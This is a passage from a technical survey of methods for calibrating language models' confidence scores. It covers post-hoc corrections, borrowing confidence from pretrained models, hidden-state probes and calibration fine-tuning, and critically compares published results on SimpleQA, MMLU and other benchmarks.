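Wu and colleagues applied isotonic regression to stated confidence on SimpleQA, using 1,000 graded answers to fit it and another 1,000 to test it. They measured the result with ECE and with their own Behavioral Alignment Score (BAS), which averages the earnings from their answer-or-abstain rule, where an error costs $t/(1-t)$, over all thresholds $t$ from 0 to 1. A right answer with score $s$ then contributes $s$, and a wrong one contributes

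$$-\int_0^s\frac{t}{1-t}\,dt=s+\ln(1-s).$$

A wrong answer given with 0.99 confidence loses 3.6 points, while a right answer gains at most 1. A model that always abstains gets a BAS of 0.

| Model | ECE before | ECE after | BAS before | BAS after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.886 | 0.036 | −3.86 | 0.001 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 0.642 | 0.060 | −0.66 | 0.000 |
| Grok-3 Mini | 0.607 | 0.017 | −0.88 | 0.026 |
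| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.681 | 0.015 | −2.97 | 0.024 |
| Phi-4 | 0.841 | 0.018 | −3.63 | 0.004 |

The correction removed nearly all of the calibration error, but it left the models about as useful as a system that never answers. Llama-3.3-70B shows why. It got 19.4% of the questions right. A constant score of 0.194 on every answer would earn

$$0.194+0.806\ln 0.806=0.020,$$

and the corrected scores earned 0.024, with a margin of error of 0.007. Scores that separated right from wrong answers perfectly would earn close to 0.194. The same calculation for Grok-3 Mini gives 0.021 for a constant score, against 0.026 for the corrected ones.

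Llama-3.3-70B's stated confidence held little information even before correction. If a system answers only the questions on which the model was most confident, its error rate averaged over every possible cut-off is 0.75, compared with about 0.81 for a random order. Isotonic regression lowered the scores because high confidence was a weak sign of correctness on these questions. This prevents harmful errors, which is very useful if the alternative is to trust the raw scores, but a system that needs 90% confidence before it answers will now hardly ever answer.

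This also explains why the correction needed so few labels. For GPT-oss-120B, fitting it on 50 graded answers gave an ECE of 0.063, about the same as fitting it on 1,000. When the best available correction is nearly constant, fitting it requires little more than an estimate of the model's accuracy.

The prompt also affected the scores, and changing it required no graded answers. When Wu and colleagues asked Llama-3.3-70B for three candidate answers with probabilities instead of one answer, its BAS rose from −2.97 to −0.25. This was a large gain, but the model still scored worse than if it had abstained on every question.

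### Borrowing confidence from the pretrained model

Grading answers to medical or mathematical questions takes experts, so several methods use the pretrained model's confidence instead of grades. They do this because post-training often makes a model overconfident, while the pretrained model it came from stays better calibrated.

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, proposed Disagreement-Aware Confidence Alignment (DACA), which fits a temperature as follows:

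1. Run the pretrained and the post-trained model on the same ungraded multiple-choice questions, and record the probabilities that each gives to the options.
2. Discard every question on which the two models prefer different options.
3. On the remaining questions, find the temperature that brings the post-trained model's probabilities $q_i(\tau)$ closest to the pretrained model's probabilities $p_i$, by minimizing the average Kullback–Leibler divergence
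$$\sum_i p_i\ln\frac{p_i}{q_i(\tau)}.$$
4. Apply this temperature to all of the post-trained model's answers. The pretrained model is no longer needed.

On MMLU, a multiple-choice test with 57 subjects, DACA cut the average ECE of Gemma-3-12B from 0.237 to 0.086. Temperature scaling with graded answers cut it only to 0.097, probably because it fitted a separate temperature for each subject on few graded questions. The reference model need not be related to the model being corrected. With Gemma-3-12B's pretrained version as the reference, GPT-4o's ECE on the medical test MedMCQA fell from 0.212 to 0.070.

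Step 2 is there because a pretrained model's confidence refers to its own answer. Suppose it gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 and the post-trained model prefers "no". To match, the post-trained model would have to give "no" 0.3, but raising the temperature can only bring its preferred option down towards 0.5, the limit at infinite temperature. Enough questions like this make the fitted temperature far too high and the model underconfident. Even a perfect match would give the wrong average confidence. If the pretrained model is right 60% of the time and the post-trained one 70%, matching would make the post-trained model's confidence average 0.6 for answers that are right 70% of the time.

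Luo and colleagues state that the best temperature for a question with $k$ options is infinite whenever the pretrained model gives the post-trained model's choice less than $1/k$. That is correct for two options but not in general for more. If the post-trained model ranks the pretrained model's favorite a close second and all but rules out the rest, a finite temperature can still fit better. *SupportCal* gives the exact condition. With a weight $w_n$ on question $n$, a finite best temperature exists if and only if

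$$\sum_n w_n\Bigl(\sum_k p_{n,k}\,z_{n,k}-\bar z_n\Bigr)>0,$$

where $z_{n,k}$ are the post-trained model's logits, $\bar z_n$ is their plain average, and $p_{n,k}$ are the pretrained model's probabilities. In words, the pretrained model has to lean, on balance, toward options that the post-trained model also rates above average. The proof looks at what happens as $1/\tau$ rises from zero, where all the options have equal probability. The divergence is a convex function of $1/\tau$ and its slope at zero is minus the weighted average of the terms in brackets. If the sum is positive, the divergence first falls and has a minimum at a finite temperature. Otherwise it only rises.

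Discarding the disagreements avoids this failure but loses a lot of data. In *SupportCal*, the median pair of models disagreed on 29% of the MedMCQA questions and 47% of the questions in MathQA, a set of math word problems. Adding back about half of the disagreements lowered the ECE, but adding back nearly all of them raised it again. The SupportCal method therefore keeps every question and gives the disagreements smaller weights. If the pretrained model gives its own top answer a probability of 0.45 and the post-trained model's answer 0.36, its relative support for the post-trained model's answer is 0.36/0.45 = 0.8. If other pretrained models give that answer an average relative support of 0.5, the question's weight is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4.

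Across 12 models on MedMCQA, the average ECE was 0.319 uncorrected, 0.067 with DACA and 0.051 with SupportCal. Across seven models on MathQA, the figures were 0.264, 0.078 and 0.057. But CAPE, which uses only the model's own probabilities, averaged over several orders of the options, did better for some models on MathQA. It lowered Llama-3-8B's ECE to 0.018, compared with 0.061 for SupportCal. On a tweet sentiment test, SupportCal's average ECE was still about 0.15.

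*Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Dual-Align, a method that compares the layers of the pretrained and post-trained models. A language model processes text in a stack of layers, and applying its final step to an earlier layer shows how probable each option is at that point. Dual-Align finds the layer where the two models' probabilities diverge most sharply. From that layer on, it measures how evenly support for the final answer is spread across the layers. It then chooses the temperature that brings the post-trained model closest to the pretrained model on both this spread and the final probabilities, giving the spread more weight where the divergence is sharper.

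| ECE on MMLU | Uncorrected | DACA | Dual-Align | Temperature from graded answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.108 | 0.078 | 0.029 | 0.015 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.167 | 0.051 | 0.024 | 0.023 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.238 | 0.168 | 0.052 | 0.052 |

On Llama-3.1-8B, matching only the final probabilities gave an ECE of 0.103 and matching only the spread gave 0.061, so the gain depended on using both. Dual-Align still produces only a single temperature. It can find a better one than DACA does, but it can't do much better than the best temperature, and the last column is a good estimate of what the best temperature achieves.

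These three methods need a fixed list of options, or a follow-up question such as P(True) that supplies one. BaseCal, by Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), works on free text. One variant, BaseCal-ReEval, feeds the post-trained model's answer to the pretrained model and takes the average probability that the pretrained model gives to the answer's tokens as the confidence. It needs no fitting, but every answer requires a pass through a second model. The other variant, BaseCal-Proj, avoids the extra pass by learning a linear map from the post-trained model's last hidden state (the vector from which the network computes the next token) to the pretrained model's, then putting the result through the pretrained model's output layer. For vectors of 4,096 numbers, the map has nearly 17 million parameters, so it counts as a correction only because the answering model is unchanged.

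For Llama-3.1-8B, the results depended heavily on the questions:

| ECE | Uncorrected | BaseCal-ReEval | BaseCal-Proj | Temperature from graded answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.173 | 0.031 | 0.039 | 0.023 |
| WebQuestions | 0.383 | 0.187 | 0.209 | 0.093 |
| Natural Questions | 0.453 | 0.246 | 0.249 | 0.046 |
| SQuAD | 0.526 | 0.296 | 0.313 | 0.091 |

On TriviaQA, borrowing the pretrained model's confidence worked nearly as well as grading answers. On the other three sets, it roughly halved the error, but a lot remained. The pretrained model evidently isn't well calibrated on those sets by this measure, which limits how good the borrowed scores can be. The theory of Nakkiran and colleagues gives no reason to expect that it would be, since the theory concerns the share of sampled answers with the same meaning, not the average probability of the tokens in one answer.

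BaseCal has an advantage over a temperature fitted to grades when the questions change. Tan and colleagues fitted each method on one dataset and tested it on another. The temperature's ECE was on average 0.089 worse than on the dataset it was fitted on, while BaseCal-Proj's hardly changed.

The case for borrowing confidence from the pretrained model is weakest for models that reason at length. Nakkiran and colleagues found that pretrained models lose their calibration when they reason step by step, and Tan and colleagues did not test reasoning models.

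### What a probe reads

A correction gives the same output to any two answers with the same score. In the worked example, it changes the score of all 100 answers from 0.9 to 0.6, and no function of the score can separate the 60 right answers from the 40 wrong ones. Suppose that another signal splits them into two groups of 50, with 45 right answers in the first and 15 in the second. Scoring the first group 0.9 and the second 0.3 would also be calibrated, and it would lower the Brier score for the 100 answers from 0.24 to 0.15. A probe is meant to extract such a signal from the model's hidden states.

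The simplest kind is linear. It multiplies each number in a hidden state $h$ by a weight, adds the results and turns the sum into a probability:

$$\hat p=\sigma(w\cdot h+b).$$

A logistic regression probe works like Platt scaling, but with thousands of inputs instead of one. Training any probe requires choosing which token and layer to read, what classifier to use, and what the labels mean.

**P(IK)** stands for the probability that "I know" the answer. Kadavath and colleagues added a small output, called a value head, that estimates this probability from the model's state at the last token of the question, before the model generates an answer. They sampled 30 answers to each training question. If 20 were right, the question went into the training data 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with "I don't know", so the head's target was 0.67. On new TriviaQA questions, the 52-billion-parameter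 model's scores were very well calibrated and had an AUROC of 0.864. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word, the head's AUROC was only 0.606 until the training data included that task.

In the original experiment, the researchers trained the whole model along with the head, so P(IK) was not a probe in the sense used here. It also scores the question rather than a particular answer, so it can't separate right answers from wrong ones to the same question. A high score doesn't always indicate knowledge, because some questions are easy to guess. A model asked for a composite number between 1 and 100 would be right about three times in four if it picked at random.

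Later work found a similar signal in frozen models. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on trivia questions, using the activations of models with 7 to 70 billion parameters after the question and before the first token of the answer. The probes predicted whether an answer would be correct better than the models' stated confidence did, including on other sets of knowledge questions. When a model replied "I don't know", its probe score tended to be low.

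Such a probe might simply detect that a question looks hard. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) tested this for one sign of difficulty, prompt length. Its linear probe used the hidden state at the last token of a programming task to predict whether the model's first attempt would pass, with an AUROC of 0.881, compared with 0.657 for prompt length alone. Before training the probe, the study removed from the hidden states whatever prompt length could linearly explain, so a simple length effect doesn't explain the result. Other signs of difficulty could still contribute.

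SAPLMA (Statement Accuracy Prediction based on Language Model Activations), introduced by Azaria and Mitchell in 2023, estimates whether a finished statement is true. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) reports that they fed true and false statements to OPT-6.7b and Llama 2-7b, both 32-layer models, and trained a separate classifier on the output of each of layers 16, 20, 24, 28 and 32. Each classifier was a small neural network with hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units. With 4,096 inputs, that is about 1.1 million parameters, compared with 4,097 for a linear probe. To check that the classifier had learned more than the facts of one subject, they trained it on five topics and tested it on a sixth.

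SAPLMA's original labels mark whether a statement is true, regardless of who wrote it, but a confidence score has to predict whether the model's own answer is right. Later studies adapted the method. *Calibrating LLM Confidence by Probing Perturbed Representation Stability* (2025) used the classifier's output as a confidence score and tried the last layer, a middle layer and one in between, because the most informative layer varies with the model and the task. *LUMOS* (2026) paired each multiple-choice question with each of its four options, scored the pairs and took the highest-scoring option as the prediction. It chose the layer with the best AUROC on separate development data, so the layer is a hyperparameter that requires labeled data to set.

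### When the frozen states are too poor

A probe can use only what the network has already computed by the chosen token and layer. A state read at the end of a question can reflect how familiar the topic is to the model, but it can't reveal a mistake the model will make halfway through a calculation. Reading the state at later tokens helps, but the model has to write them first.

Even then, the hidden states may hold little that the text doesn't already show. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) studied models that pass each token through the same layers several times. For responses that had not yet stated an answer after 48 tokens, a probe on the hidden states predicted whether the eventual answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.758. Across different questions, however, the hidden states did no better than the best classifier that read only the visible text.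 They did carry a signal when comparing two answers to the same question. The test included only 412 responses, 45 of which were wrong.

A signal can also be present but depend on the form of the training examples. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) ran SAPLMA and other probes on statements before and after changing their form, and concluded that the models' representations of truth depend on superficial resemblance to those examples. A probe trained on such representations has the same weakness, however many labels it is trained with.

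A low AUROC doesn't show whether the states lack information about the answer's correctness or hold it in a form that a linear probe cannot read. A larger classifier can help only in the second case, and it overfits more easily when there are few labels. Pretraining teaches a network to predict the next token, which doesn't guarantee that its states represent whether its own answer is right in a form a probe can read. Further training of the weights can create such a representation.

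## What does supervised calibration-tuning do to a model, and what does it gain?

Supervised calibration-tuning trains a model on its own graded answers. The name goes back to a recipe that Kapoor and colleagues published in 2024.

### The 2024 recipe

1. The answering model answers each training question, always picking the most probable next token.
2. A grader marks each answer right or wrong. For multiple choice, a program checks the chosen option. For free text, another model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, compares the answer with a reference answer.
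3. A prompt shows the model the question and its answer, and asks whether the answer is correct. The reply is "i" for no or "ii" for yes.
4. Training adjusts a LoRA adapter so that the reply matches the grade, with a penalty for drifting from the original model's predictions.
5. The researchers fit a temperature to the replies, using 2,000 graded answers that they kept out of training.

The confidence score is the probability of "ii" as a share of the two replies, so the method amounts to P(True) with training added. For a question $x$ and an answer $a$, the loss is

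$$\mathcal L=-\ln P_\theta(v\mid x,a)+\kappa\,\mathrm{JSD}(p_0,p_\theta),$$

where $v$ is the reply that matches the grade and $\kappa$ sets the strength of the penalty. If an answer is right with probability $p$ and has the score $c$, the first term averages $-p\ln c-(1-p)\ln(1-c)$. This is smallest when $c=p$, so the loss favors the true probability, as the Brier score does.

The second term is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the original model's probabilities for the tokens of an answer, $p_0$, and the tuned model's, $p_\theta$. With $m$ as the average of the two, it is

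$$\mathrm{JSD}(p_0,p_\theta)=\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(p_0\,\|\,m)+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(p_\theta\,\|\,m),$$

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The penalty is zero if training has left these probabilities unchanged, and it can never exceed $\ln 2$.

The system answers with the original weights and switches the adapter on only to estimate confidence in the answer, so the answers and their accuracy stay the same. Kapoor and colleagues consider the switching a drawback and would prefer a single model that does both.

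They tested six models: LLaMA-2 7B, LLaMA-2 13B and Mistral 7B, each in a pretrained and a chat version. The roughly 20,000 training examples came from 16 public datasets covering science, common sense, reading and math. The main test was MMLU, which is not one of the 16. They used it both in its usual multiple-choice form and in an open-ended form without the options.

### What the training gains

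Kapoor and colleagues compared the full recipe with a probe on the frozen model's last layer. On multiple-choice MMLU, the probe alone beat the training-free estimators. On the open-ended version, only training the network itself worked well. A probe trained on multiple-choice questions failed to transfer to open-ended ones. An adapter trained on multiple-choice questions did better on open-ended questions than even a probe trained on open-ended questions. This comparison may somewhat understate how well probes can work, since the last layer isn't always the most informative.

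The researchers measured the baselines' ECE after temperature scaling, so the calibration comparison was fair to them. Stated confidence was still poorly calibrated. Agreement among ten samples was well calibrated but did poorly at separating right answers from wrong ones. The tuned models also had a higher AUROC, which rescaling can't explain because temperature doesn't change the AUROC of a yes-or-no score.

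GPT-3.5 Turbo graded the open-ended answers, so small differences in ECE on these questions could come from grading errors. In a check on five MMLU subjects, its estimate of a model's accuracy differed from that of human graders by 8.7 percentage points on average.

The penalty greatly improved calibration. Averaged over the six models, ECE was 0.299 without it and 0.108 with it, while AUROC hardly changed, from 0.702 to 0.716. The penalty therefore mainly corrected the scale of the scores rather than their order. It may help by limiting memorization. Training ran for 10,000 steps of 32 examples, so the adapter was trained on each example about 16 times and could have learned to predict their grades with too much confidence. The penalty wasn't needed to protect the answers, since those come from the original weights.

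The recipe needs fewer labels than the full dataset contains. Training on 1,000 graded answers was almost as good as training on 20,000, and the improvement slowed after about 5,000.

On 62 easy programming problems, a kind of task absent from the training data, AUROC rose for all three models tested. ECE fell for the pretrained Mistral 7B, from 0.702 to 0.214, but rose slightly for the other two. The AUROC of 0.80 for LLaMA-2 7B means little, because that model solved only two of the problems.

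Kapoor and colleagues also had 181 people answer MMLU questions with help from Mistral 7B Instruct. Participants followed the model's advice more often when a calibrated confidence score was high, and they largely ignored random scores. The calibrated scores helped the weakest participants most and had little effect on average accuracy. This evidence is preliminary because each version of the study had only about 20 people.

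### Does the adapter learn self-knowledge?

A tuned model could produce good confidence scores in several ways. It might recognize topics on which its answers are often wrong, or check whether an answer fits the question. It might also detect something in its internal states that indicates it is guessing, which is the only one of these that would be self-knowledge in a strong sense.

To isolate the first possibility, Kapoor and colleagues replaced the answers in the training data with wrong ones but kept the original grades. If the model had correctly answered "Canberra" when asked for Australia's capital, the altered example would show "Sydney", still graded "correct". The only pattern left to learn was which questions the model tends to get right. An adapter trained this way did about as well as the probe, but clearly worse than one trained on the real answers. Recognizing hard questions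 therefore explains part of the gain, and checking the answer adds to it.

A later experiment supports this. In *ConfTuner*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B to state its confidence after its answer, and its AUROC averaged 0.674 over five tests. When the prompt asked for the confidence first, the AUROC was still 0.643, so most of the signal came from the question alone.

Kapoor and colleagues then trained models to judge one another's answers. Mistral 7B ranked LLaMA-2 7B's answers better than LLaMA-2 7B ranked its own. In another test, a classifier that read only general-purpose sentence embeddings, which contain nothing about the answering model's internal states, did about as well as the probe. Kapoor and colleagues conclude that the scores probably don't depend on anything specific to the model that wrote the answer. Kadavath and colleagues had instead suggested that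 models are best at evaluating their own answers.

The cross-model result doesn't prove that LLaMA-2 has no access to its own uncertainty. Mistral 7B is more capable, so it may be able to produce more of the correct answers, and that could outweigh any advantage LLaMA-2 has in judging its own. A cleaner test would use two equally capable models. The experiments do show that good scores don't require self-knowledge, and much of what calibration-tuning teaches is closer to grading answers than to recognizing one's own uncertainty.

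Calibration-tuning is useful in practice because it lets a small open model score a closed model's answers. Li and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to score GPT-4o's answers. Its scores had an average ECE of 0.097 and an AUROC of 0.628, compared with 0.164 and 0.595 for GPT-4o's own stated confidence. Asking GPT-4o three times for several candidate answers and averaging the stated confidence gave a better AUROC, 0.641, but a worse ECE, 0.150.

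### What later methods train

Later methods change what the model learns to produce. ConfTuner trains the confidence number that a model states. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) train the model to hedge in ordinary language. CALM (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*) changes the probabilities of the answers themselves. SECL (Hedna, Strich and colleagues, 2026, *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation*) keeps updating the weights while the model is in use.

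| Method | Training target | Loss | Post-hoc correction among the baselines? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConfTuner | Whether the model's own answer was right | A Brier score over the possible numbers | No |
| Hedged wording | Sentences that hedge more when sampled answers disagree | Ordinary next-token loss | No |
| CALM | Correct answers, with probabilities as even as the task allows | Next-token loss, combined with entropy | Yes, temperature scaling |
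| SECL | The original model's judgment of its own answer | Squared difference | Not in the two main baselines, but in a separate comparison |

Unlike the 2024 recipe, ConfTuner, the hedging method and CALM can all change accuracy. ConfTuner and the hedging method can do so because the same tuned model writes both the answer and the confidence. CALM can because it changes the probabilities from which the model picks its answers.

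### Training a model to state its confidence

Stated confidence is hard to train because a single answer is either right or wrong, which doesn't show how confident the model should have been. Two earlier methods that Li and colleagues used as baselines address this by sampling more responses. SaySelf draws 100 responses per question and uses their consistency as the target confidence. LACIE draws ten and has a model judge how confident each sounds, then trains on pairs of better and worse responses.

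ConfTuner needs only one graded answer per question. Suppose the model can state any whole number $i$ from 0 to $N$, where $N$ is 100 for percentages, and gives each a probability $q_i$. For a grade $y$ of 1 or 0, the loss is

$$\ell(q,y)=\sum_{i=0}^{N}q_i\left(y-\frac iN\right)^2.$$

If the model gives "90" a probability of 0.7 and "50" a probability of 0.3, the loss is 0.7 × 0.81 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.642 for a wrong answer and 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.082 for a right one.

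Li and colleagues prove that the expected value of this loss is smallest when the model always states the available number closest to the answer's true probability of being right. The loss is an average of the Brier penalties for each number, weighted by how likely the model is to state it, and the closest number has the smallest expected penalty. For an answer that is right 60% of the time, the model above has an expected loss of 0.306, and one that always states "60" has an expected loss of 0.24.

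The researchers trained LoRA adapters for three models on 2,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require combining several facts. They tested them on HotpotQA and four other datasets. The table gives the averages over all five and includes LACIE, the baseline with the lowest average ECE.

| Model | ECE: untuned | ECE: LACIE | ECE: ConfTuner | AUROC: untuned | AUROC: LACIE | AUROC: ConfTuner |
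|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.277 | 0.239 | 0.108 | 0.592 | 0.623 | 0.674 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.378 | 0.340 | 0.287 | 0.616 | 0.646 | 0.686 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.439 | 0.368 | 0.188 | 0.522 | 0.580 | 0.681 |

The proof describes the minimum of the loss, and training doesn't always get near it. On HotpotQA, the dataset used for training, Qwen2.5-7B still had an ECE of 0.421 with an accuracy of 29%. Stating 29% confidence for every answer would have brought the ECE close to zero.

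Tuning also reduced accuracy somewhat. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell on all five tests, by 2.3 percentage points on average. The researchers added a next-token loss for this model because without it the model sometimes repeated itself or left out the confidence. They didn't use it for the other two models, where it made ECE worse on HotpotQA.

ConfTuner looks less impressive next to other ways of getting a score from Llama-3.1-8B:

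| Score, averaged over five tests | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, untuned | 0.277 | 0.592 |
| P(True), untuned | 0.343 | 0.669 |
| Linear classifier on the frozen last hidden state | 0.131 | 0.656 |
| ConfTuner | 0.108 | 0.674 |

The tuned model's AUROC is only 0.005 above that of P(True), which requires no training, and on TriviaQA P(True) did much better, at 0.775 against 0.682. The classifier, which started from a copy of the model's output layer, achieved more than three-quarters of the tuned model's AUROC gain over the untuned model's stated confidence, without changing the model. So most of the useful information was already available in the untuned model, but its stated confidence didn't reflect it.

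ConfTuner's clear gain is in calibration, but a fitted correction also improves calibration, and none of the baselines had one. The 2,000 graded answers could have been used to fit Platt scaling for P(True). Li and colleagues argue that existing corrections don't apply directly to stated confidence, but Wu and colleagues' use of isotonic regression shows that some do. A correction fitted on HotpotQA might have transferred badly to the other tests, where accuracy was very different. ConfTuner may have an advantage there, but the experiment doesn't show whether it does.

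The better scores had some practical value. When Li and colleagues had the tuned Qwen2.5-7B revise answers whose confidence was below 0.5, its accuracy rose from 28.3% to 29.3% on HotpotQA and from 40.9% to 42.5% on TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions. The untuned model's accuracy fell slightly on both.

### Training a model to hedge

Most people don't ask a chatbot for a percentage, so Tao, Yeh and colleagues wanted Qwen3-8B to express doubt in words without a special prompt. For each of 200 SimpleQA questions, they sampled ten answers from the model and assigned one of five confidence levels based on how much the answers disagreed. They then chose 40 sentences expressing that level from a set written by four commercial models, including GPT-5. They trained a LoRA adapter on the resulting 8,000 pairs with the ordinary next-token loss.

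The confidence level comes from the model's own consistency, so nobody has to grade its answers. But the commercial models received the correct answer to each question and included it in their sentences. The training data therefore pairs doubtful wording with correct answers, including some that Qwen3-8B presumably didn't know.

A small language model fitted to human ratings converts each hedge into a number from 0 to 100 so that the result can be measured. The model's root-mean-square error was about 7 points, compared with 14 for GPT-5 given a direct prompt.

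| Qwen3-8B | SimpleQA: ECE | SimpleQA: AUROC | Natural Questions: ECE | Natural Questions: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording, ordinary prompt | 0.778 | 0.479 | 0.440 | 0.501 |
| Wording, told to hedge when unsure | 0.715 | 0.663 | 0.407 | 0.565 |
| Wording, after fine-tuning | 0.755 | 0.577 | 0.284 | 0.733 |
| P(True) | 0.757 | 0.559 | 0.477 | 0.729 |
| Semantic uncertainty over samples | 0.486 | 0.749 | 0.388 | 0.725 |

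On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, a single hedged response from the fine-tuned model ranked the answers as well as the sampling method that had supplied the confidence levels used in training. On SimpleQA, the source of the training questions, telling the model to hedge worked better than fine-tuning. Tao, Yeh and colleagues report no post-hoc correction of any of these scores, so the ECE columns compare raw scores. ECE leaves out refusals, while AUROC counts them as zero confidence.

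### Changing the answer probabilities during training

A temperature fitted on one kind of question may be wrong for another. CALM therefore tries to produce a model whose probabilities are less extreme on every kind of question. It does this by raising their entropy, which is highest when all the options are equally likely.

Raising entropy without limit would turn every answer into a random guess. CALM therefore sets up a bilevel optimization, in which one optimization problem contains another:

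$$\max_{\alpha,\theta}\ \frac1{|V|}\sum_{x\in V}H\bigl(f_{\alpha,\theta}(\cdot\mid x)\bigr)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\theta\in\arg\min_{\theta'}L_{\text{train}}(\theta',\alpha).$$

Here $H$ is the entropy of the model's predictions $f$ on a set $V$ of held-out inputs, $\theta$ is the trained weights, and $L_{\text{train}}$ is the usual loss for predicting the correct text. The extra parameters $\alpha$ give each token in the vocabulary its own temperature and upward or downward shift. The method is designed to find the most even probabilities among models that fit the training data as well as possible.

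Solving this exactly would take far too much computation, so Jin and colleagues approximate it. At each step, they train a temporary copy of the model on 20 batches to estimate how much lower the training loss could go. They then move the parameters against the direction

$$d=g_{\text{ent}}+\lambda g_q,\qquad\lambda=\max\left(\frac{\gamma\lVert g_q\rVert^2-\langle g_q,g_{\text{ent}}\rangle}{\lVert g_q\rVert^2},\,0\right),$$

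where $g_{\text{ent}}$ is the gradient of the negative entropy, $g_q$ is the gradient of the gap between the current training loss and the copy's, and $\gamma$ is a positive constant. If raising entropy already closes the gap fast enough, $\lambda$ is zero. Otherwise $\lambda$ is just large enough to pull the model back toward the task.

Entropy doesn't depend on how often the model is right, so it gives a direction for changing the probabilities but doesn't determine how far they should move. A model that started out underconfident would become less well calibrated. Jin and colleagues chose the learning rates that gave the lowest ECE among runs that kept at least 80% of the original accuracy, so graded answers helped determine how far the probabilities moved.

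CALM and temperature scaling were compared on multiple-choice questions from MMLU and three other datasets. In one setting, the training data for both methods was Alpaca, a collection of general instructions and responses. In the other, it was multiple-choice questions of the same kind as the test.

| ECE | Llama-3.1 | Vicuna-7B | OLMo-2-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 0.178 | 0.058 | 0.112 | 0.335 |
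| Temperature, from Alpaca | 0.251 | 0.095 | 0.061 | 0.274 |
| CALM, from Alpaca | 0.105 | 0.038 | 0.088 | 0.082 |
| Temperature, from multiple choice | 0.022 | 0.029 | 0.059 | 0.056 |
| CALM, from multiple choice | 0.175 | 0.038 | 0.086 | 0.253 |

With matching questions, temperature scaling had the lower ECE on all four models and left accuracy unchanged. With Alpaca, CALM had the lower ECE on three of the four. The fitted temperatures explain much of the reversal. For Llama-3.1, the best temperature was 2.18 on multiple-choice questions but 0.53 on Alpaca, so the Alpaca temperature sharpened probabilities that needed flattening.

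This supports the claim that temperatures transfer badly, but Alpaca is an unusually poor source for a temperature, because predicting the words of a long response has little in common with choosing a multiple-choice option. Jin and colleagues didn't test a temperature fitted on a different multiple-choice set, or methods such as DACA that fit a temperature without graded answers.

In CALM's best-looking result, training on Alpaca also cut Mistral-7B's accuracy from 59.8% to 51.6%. When the researchers replaced the separate adjustment for each token with a single shared one, accuracy was 59.9% but ECE was 0.314. Llama-3.1's accuracy fell by only 2.4 points on the multiple-choice test, but by an average of 5.8 points over five general benchmarks. Results for both models also varied a lot between seeds. Jin and colleagues report no AUROC, so it is unclear whether the new probabilities separate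 right from wrong answers any better.

The nested optimization seems to matter, because training with a fixed penalty that encouraged entropy, with no constraint, gave a higher ECE than CALM on all four models in the Alpaca setting. CALM also did best on average with free-text answers. After training on PopQA and testing on 300 TriviaQA questions, the ECE of sample agreement averaged 0.067, versus 0.085 for the original models. Most of that gain came from Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, and this comparison didn't include temperature scaling.

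### Updating the weights without labels

SECL replaces the grader with the model's own judgment. It relies on the finding that some models' P(True) is better calibrated than the confidence they state. To offset models' tendency to accept whatever answer they are shown, SECL compares the answer $a$ with $K$ alternatives $d_1$ to $d_K$:

$$c^*=\frac{e^{P_{\text{True}}(a)/\tau}}{e^{P_{\text{True}}(a)/\tau}+\sum_{k=1}^{K}e^{P_{\text{True}}(d_k)/\tau}}.$$

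The alternatives are the other options of a multiple-choice question, or four plausible answers that the model generates. The original model, with its adapter off, always computes this score, so errors in the updates can't corrupt the target.

If the model states a confidence $c$, the update aims for

$$\hat c=c+0.5\times\mathrm{clip}(c^*-c,\,-0.15,\,0.15),$$

where "clip" limits the difference to the given range, and the loss is $(c-\hat c)^2$. A stated confidence of 0.90 with a self-check of 0.30 gives a difference of −0.60, which the limit cuts to −0.15. The new target is 0.825. Small steps keep one bad self-check from doing much damage.

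Running the self-check on every question would take a lot of compute, so SECL monitors the entropy of the model's output. A sustained rise suggests that a new kind of question has arrived, and SECL then updates the model over the next 50 questions, skipping those where the two scores nearly agree. It trained on only 6% to 26% of a stream of 2,000 questions, which moved from math to general knowledge, science and common misconceptions.

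SECL cut the ECE of stated confidence by 56% to 78% across four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. For Llama 3.2 3B, the ECE fell from 0.170 to 0.050, lower than the 0.065 of the self-check used as the target. Hedna and colleagues selected models whose self-check was better calibrated than their stated confidence, so the results don't apply to models without that advantage.

The formula for the self-check suggests a reason for caution. For Llama 3.2 3B, the researchers set $\tau$ to 0.7. Even if the model is certain that its answer is true and that four alternatives are false, the score is only

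$$\frac{e^{1/0.7}}{e^{1/0.7}+4}=0.51.$$

With three alternatives, the limit is 0.58, so the target pulls down every high confidence score, whether the answer is right or wrong. This lowers the ECE of an overconfident model that is often wrong, but it doesn't require better information about individual answers. It could also explain why the tuned model beat its own target, since scores between the original ones, which are too high, and the target, which is too low, can be closer to the actual accuracy than either.

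Hedna's (2026) master's thesis, *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation*, lists a trade-off between calibration and discrimination among the method's limitations, and notes that calibration did not improve uniformly across the four kinds of question. The updates are also fragile. With 20 questions per round instead of 50, the ECE for Llama 3.2 3B was 0.114. When the system discarded earlier updates instead of building on them, the ECE rose to 0.237 and AUROC fell below 0.5.

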